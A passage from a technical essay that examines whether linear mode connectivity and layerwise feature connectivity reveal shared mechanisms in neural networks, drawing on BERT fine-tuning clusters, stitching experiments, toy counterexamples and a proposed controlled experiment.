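A barrier also doesn't determine what the new mechanism will be. In the Dominoes dataset, the cue is a picture of clothing attached to each CIFAR-10 image. With only the barrier term, accuracy was 74.2% without the clothing and 40.4% with it. Accuracy with random clothing was almost the same, 41.8%, so the extra picture may simply have disrupted the network. Lubana and colleagues instead attribute such drops to networks learning to go against the cue.

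### Which way does the implication run?

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks can't be linearly connected, even after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order, they must have different mechanisms. To use LMC as a sign of shared mechanism, we need the converse, that connected networks have similar mechanisms. Adilova and colleagues describe the conjecture in this converse form. Lubana and colleagues present a proof as support for their conjecture, but it also concerns the converse. It shows that two networks with one hidden layer can't be linearly connected under any reordering of their neurons if they rely on attributes of different complexity. An attribute's complexity is roughly the number of times the class alternates as the attribute increases.

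The central step of the proof is also relevant to LLFC. The networks in the proof fit every training example exactly, and their output is the unweighted average of their ReLU neurons' outputs. As α changes, each neuron's pre-activation changes linearly, so its output is a convex function of α. If the loss is zero along the whole line, the average of these convex functions is constant. Each neuron's output must then be linear in α, because no other neuron's output can bend downwards to offset an upward bend. So no neuron's pre-activation has opposite signs in the two networks, which is weak additivity.

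The first layer in this model has no missing term, so weak additivity makes the hidden features interpolate exactly, and the output then interpolates too. Zero loss along the line is therefore equivalent to LLFC with c = 1, so neither can indicate shared mechanism better than the other. They can differ only in networks outside this model, such as deeper ones or ones with trained output weights.

Lubana and colleagues checked the theory by training networks with 512 hidden neurons on 50,000 artificial examples, each with two attributes. A single threshold on one attribute separated the classes, while the classes alternated several times as the other increased. Networks were linearly connected when they relied on the same attribute but not when they relied on different ones. In one case, networks that relied on the same attribute were connected only after their neurons were reordered.

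They also compared the fraction of neurons active in each network, and found that it differed little between connected pairs and a lot between the others. This is a crude measure of whether activation patterns match. Suppose networks A and B each have two neurons and receive two inputs. In A, one neuron is active on both inputs and the other on neither. In B, each neuron is active on a different input. Half of each network's neurons are active on each input, but no reordering of the neurons makes the patterns match.

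The theorem doesn't cover networks that rely on different attributes of equal complexity. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that dissimilar networks could be connected in this case, since the average of any two exact solutions to a linear regression is also an exact solution, whichever inputs they use. They consider the exception mainly theoretical, because a network trained on data with several equally simple cues tends to learn them all. That argument doesn't apply if each network trains on data in which only one of the cues is informative.

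### Clusters of fine-tuned language models

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied mechanisms that arose without an artificial cue. It compared copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. In the main task, MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often succeed by checking whether the sentences use the same words, but this shortcut fails on pairs like "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog". The HANS test set contains such pairs.

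For every pair of models, Juneja and colleagues measured the *convexity gap*, the largest barrier on any part of the line between the two models. They used these gaps to divide the models for each task into two clusters. The table shows each cluster's mean score on ordinary validation data and on data designed to expose shortcuts or test unfamiliar cases.

| Task | Score | Ordinary data: larger cluster | Ordinary data: smaller cluster | Diagnostic data: larger cluster | Diagnostic data: smaller cluster |
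|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | Correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

For MNLI, the smaller cluster contained 12 of the 100 models, and all 12 relied heavily on shared words. Loss barriers measured only on ordinary sentences revealed a difference that accuracy on those sentences barely showed. Juneja and colleagues also tried to align neurons within each attention head, but the algorithm left them in their original order. Neuron order is therefore less likely to explain the barriers, though other permutations may exist.

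Models in the same cluster share a mechanism less consistently than it appears from the averages. Within the larger MNLI cluster, HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points, so linearly connected models differed considerably in how much they used the shortcut. Their average accuracy was 30.1%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so most of them still relied on it. The QQP clusters differed more in ordinary performance than on the diagnostic data, relative to the spread within the larger cluster. The smaller CoLA cluster contained only one of the 48 models.

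RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but did not form clear clusters. The distance between two models' weights also predicted their behaviour well, so the barrier may partly be a proxy for distance.

These barriers also rule out exact LLFC between BERT models in different clusters, even though the models all started from the same pretrained weights. By Bürgin and colleagues' bound, a cross-entropy barrier of 0.2 requires a typical distance of at least 0.14 between the interpolated model's scores and the averaged scores.

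### Connected networks that make different predictions

Other evidence suggests that linearly connected networks can differ substantially in what they compute. Yunis and colleagues (2022), whose paper forms a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), trained several networks whose entire convex hull had low loss, meaning that any weighted average of their weights worked well, not just averages of pairs. The networks at the corners of the hull were each accurate, but only a small number of correct predictions were common to all of them.

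This finding depends on the number of networks compared. Ten networks with 5% error and independent mistakes would all be right on 60% of images, while any two of them must both be right on at least 90%. Networks can also make different mistakes while relying on the same properties of the input, for example if they set slightly different thresholds for the same shape. So the result is evidence against treating LMC as functional equality, but it doesn't show that the networks had different mechanisms.

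Adilova and colleagues also cite Frankle and colleagues' finding of no simple correlation between LMC and functional similarity. In contrast, they cite evidence that networks sampled near a trained network add less to an ensemble than independently trained networks do, presumably because neighbouring networks are too similar.

### What a feature test could add

If two networks reach the same loss through different mechanisms, averaging their weights could produce features unlike those of either network. The loss could still stay the same if the later layers didn't depend on the altered features, or if mistakes on some images offset improvements on others. Comparing features at each layer could reveal the change and the layer where it begins.

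A feature test can also be applied to images where the two networks' outputs differ and a loss barrier is hard to interpret. These images are the most likely to reveal different mechanisms.

When the loss is convex, exact LLFC with c = 1 rules out a barrier, so any pair that passes this version of the feature test also passes the loss test. Some pairs may pass only the loss test. The feature test is a better sign of shared mechanism if those pairs mostly rely on different cues. If the scale factor c can differ from 1, a pair may pass the feature test but fail the loss test.

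### Exchanging layers between networks

The stitching experiments of Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that networks with LLFC process information in similar ways. In these experiments, B's later layers received A's features without a trained layer to translate them.

For the spawned VGG-16 networks, which had errors of about 7%, the result depended on where the switch from A to B took place:

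| Last layer from A | Error after stitching |
|---|---|
| First convolution, group 1 | 7.20% |
| First convolution, group 2 | 8.39% |
| Second convolution, group 2 | 9.91% |
| First convolution, group 3 | 11.84% |
| Second convolution, group 3 | 9.55% |
| First convolution, group 4 | 7.61% |
| First convolution, group 5 | 6.91% |

The networks are most interchangeable when stitched near either end, partly because the stitched network then comes almost entirely from one original. The middle positions are therefore a harder test. For ResNet-20, the stitched networks averaged 11.1% error over nine positions, compared with about 8.6% for the originals. Only stitching after the last block came within 1.8 points of the originals.

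Zhou and colleagues conclude that networks with LLFC encode similar information. Their results support this for spawned networks, which share their early training. But they didn't stitch unconnected or aligned pairs, so the results don't show that LLFC makes stitching work. Stitching can also succeed between networks that use different cues.

### Two networks that use different cues

For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its class is either positive or negative. In the training data, both numbers always have the sign of the class, so either number alone predicts the class perfectly.

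Network A's two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁), and it outputs the first minus the second, which equals x₁. Network B does the same with x₂, so A relies only on x₁ and B only on x₂. The table compares their hidden features with those of the midpoint network.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Features of A | Features of B | Averaged features | Midpoint features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
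| (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

On every input like those in training, LLFC holds exactly with c = 1, and every network on the line between A and B has zero error, so neither test detects that A and B use different cues. The cues only need to have the same sign, not the same value, as the input (3, 1) shows.

Commutativity and stitching do no better. A and B have the same output weights, so the missing term is zero for every input, even when the cues conflict. For the same reason, A's hidden features work perfectly with B's output layer, but the stitched network computes x₁, as A does. Successful stitching shows that B's later layers can use the features from A's early layers, but not that B's early layers extract those features from the same part of the input.

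LLFC fails in this example only when the cues have opposite signs. Even then, the cosine for (3, −1) is 0.95, although A and B give opposite answers. If such inputs are rare, averaging over a test set hides them almost completely. For example, if 2% of images have an interpolation gap of 0.3 and the rest have a gap of 0.001, the mean is only 0.007. Reporting the largest gaps along with the mean would be more informative.

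LLFC relates the interpolated network's features to those of its endpoints, but the endpoints' features don't have to be similar. The A–B gaps show that they differ, although Adilova and colleagues describe Zhou and colleagues' work as showing that linearly connected models have similar features in every layer.

### Functionally equivalent features

Chen and colleagues propose a condition that sounds closer to shared mechanism. Two networks have *functionally equivalent features* if there is an invertible transformation τ for each layer such that, for every input,

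τ_(ℓ+1)(H_B^(ℓ+1)) = F_A^(ℓ+1)(τ_ℓ(H_B^(ℓ)))

Here H_B^(ℓ) denotes B's features at layer ℓ, and F_A^(ℓ+1) is the operation A's next layer performs. If we translate B's features into A's format and apply A's next layer, we get B's features at the next layer, also translated into A's format. This is like stitching at every layer, with an invertible translation allowed. Chen and colleagues derive this property from exact LLFC.

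Two functionally equivalent networks can still use different cues. Networks A and B satisfy the equation for every input, with no translation, because they have the same output layer. The equation starts from the first layer's features, so it doesn't restrict how the first layer obtains them. Chen and colleagues' more abstract definition includes the input but allows it its own invertible transformation, such as exchanging x₁ and x₂, which turns A's computation into B's. To capture mechanism in Lubana and colleagues' sense, the definition would have to leave the input unchanged.

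### Errors in both directions

Two networks can also fail LLFC even when they share a mechanism. The networks in the earlier example with an unused neuron failed it, although they had identical outputs for every input and therefore the same mechanism by any behavioural test.

The table summarizes how the two tests classify small examples whose mechanisms are known. LMC here refers to the error rate.

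| Pair | Same mechanism? | LMC | LLFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different cues that always agree in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identical outputs, different unused neurons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same function, neurons swapped | Yes | No | No |
| Disjoint neurons in two hidden layers, same cue | Yes | Yes | Only at the midpoint |
| Disjoint neurons in two hidden layers, different cues that always agree | No | Yes | Only at the midpoint |

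In the last two rows, LLFC gives the same result whether or not the networks share a mechanism. If the two cues always have equal values, changing which cue B reads changes none of the features, so no test of features on those inputs can distinguish the pairs. These examples show that errors are possible, but not how often they occur in trained networks.

### A test that could decide

Testing feature connectivity in networks with controlled mechanisms would answer the question more directly. Lubana and colleagues controlled the mechanisms of their deep networks but tested connectivity through loss and accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues tested features without controlling the mechanisms.

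One could add two equally simple cues to a set of images, such as boxes in opposite halves of each image, and train a network on both. Two copies of this network would then continue training separately. In different-cue pairs, one copy would train on images with the first cue randomized, and the other on images with the second cue randomized. In same-cue pairs, both copies would train with the same cue randomized, but with different data orders. The cues need to be equally simple because that is when Lubana and colleagues' theory allows dissimilar networks to be connected.

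Varying the amount of shared training should give connected and unconnected pairs of both kinds. The two groups should have similar distances between their weights, since Juneja and colleagues found that distance alone predicted behaviour. Testing independently trained pairs, with and without alignment, would show whether the results extend beyond spawned pairs.

To confirm which cue each network uses, one would randomize one cue at a time and then show images on which the cues conflict. The connectivity tests would use separate images on which the cues agree:

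- the loss and error barriers
- the interpolation gap at every layer, for several values of α on both sides of the midpoint
- the commutativity distance
- the error after stitching in both directions, at every layer
- the A–B gap and the distance between the weights, as baselines

One could score each measure by the probability that it rates a random same-cue pair as more similar than a random different-cue pair. A score of 0.5 would mean that the measure carries no information about mechanism, and 1 would mean that it separates the two kinds of pair perfectly. Pairs with almost no barrier would be the most informative, because LMC treats them all alike. If the interpolation gap separated same-cue from different-cue pairs among these, LLFC would detect a difference that LMC misses. But if the A–B gap separated them equally well, interpolating the weights would be unnecessary.

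Repeating the measurements on images with conflicting cues would show whether the choice of images limits the tests. Stitching would be especially useful on these images. If a stitched network that takes only its first three layers from A follows A's cue, those layers have already determined which cue the network uses. But if LLFC separated the connected pairs only on conflicting images, it would be of little use for detecting mechanisms, because the two networks' predictions on those images already show which cue each one follows.
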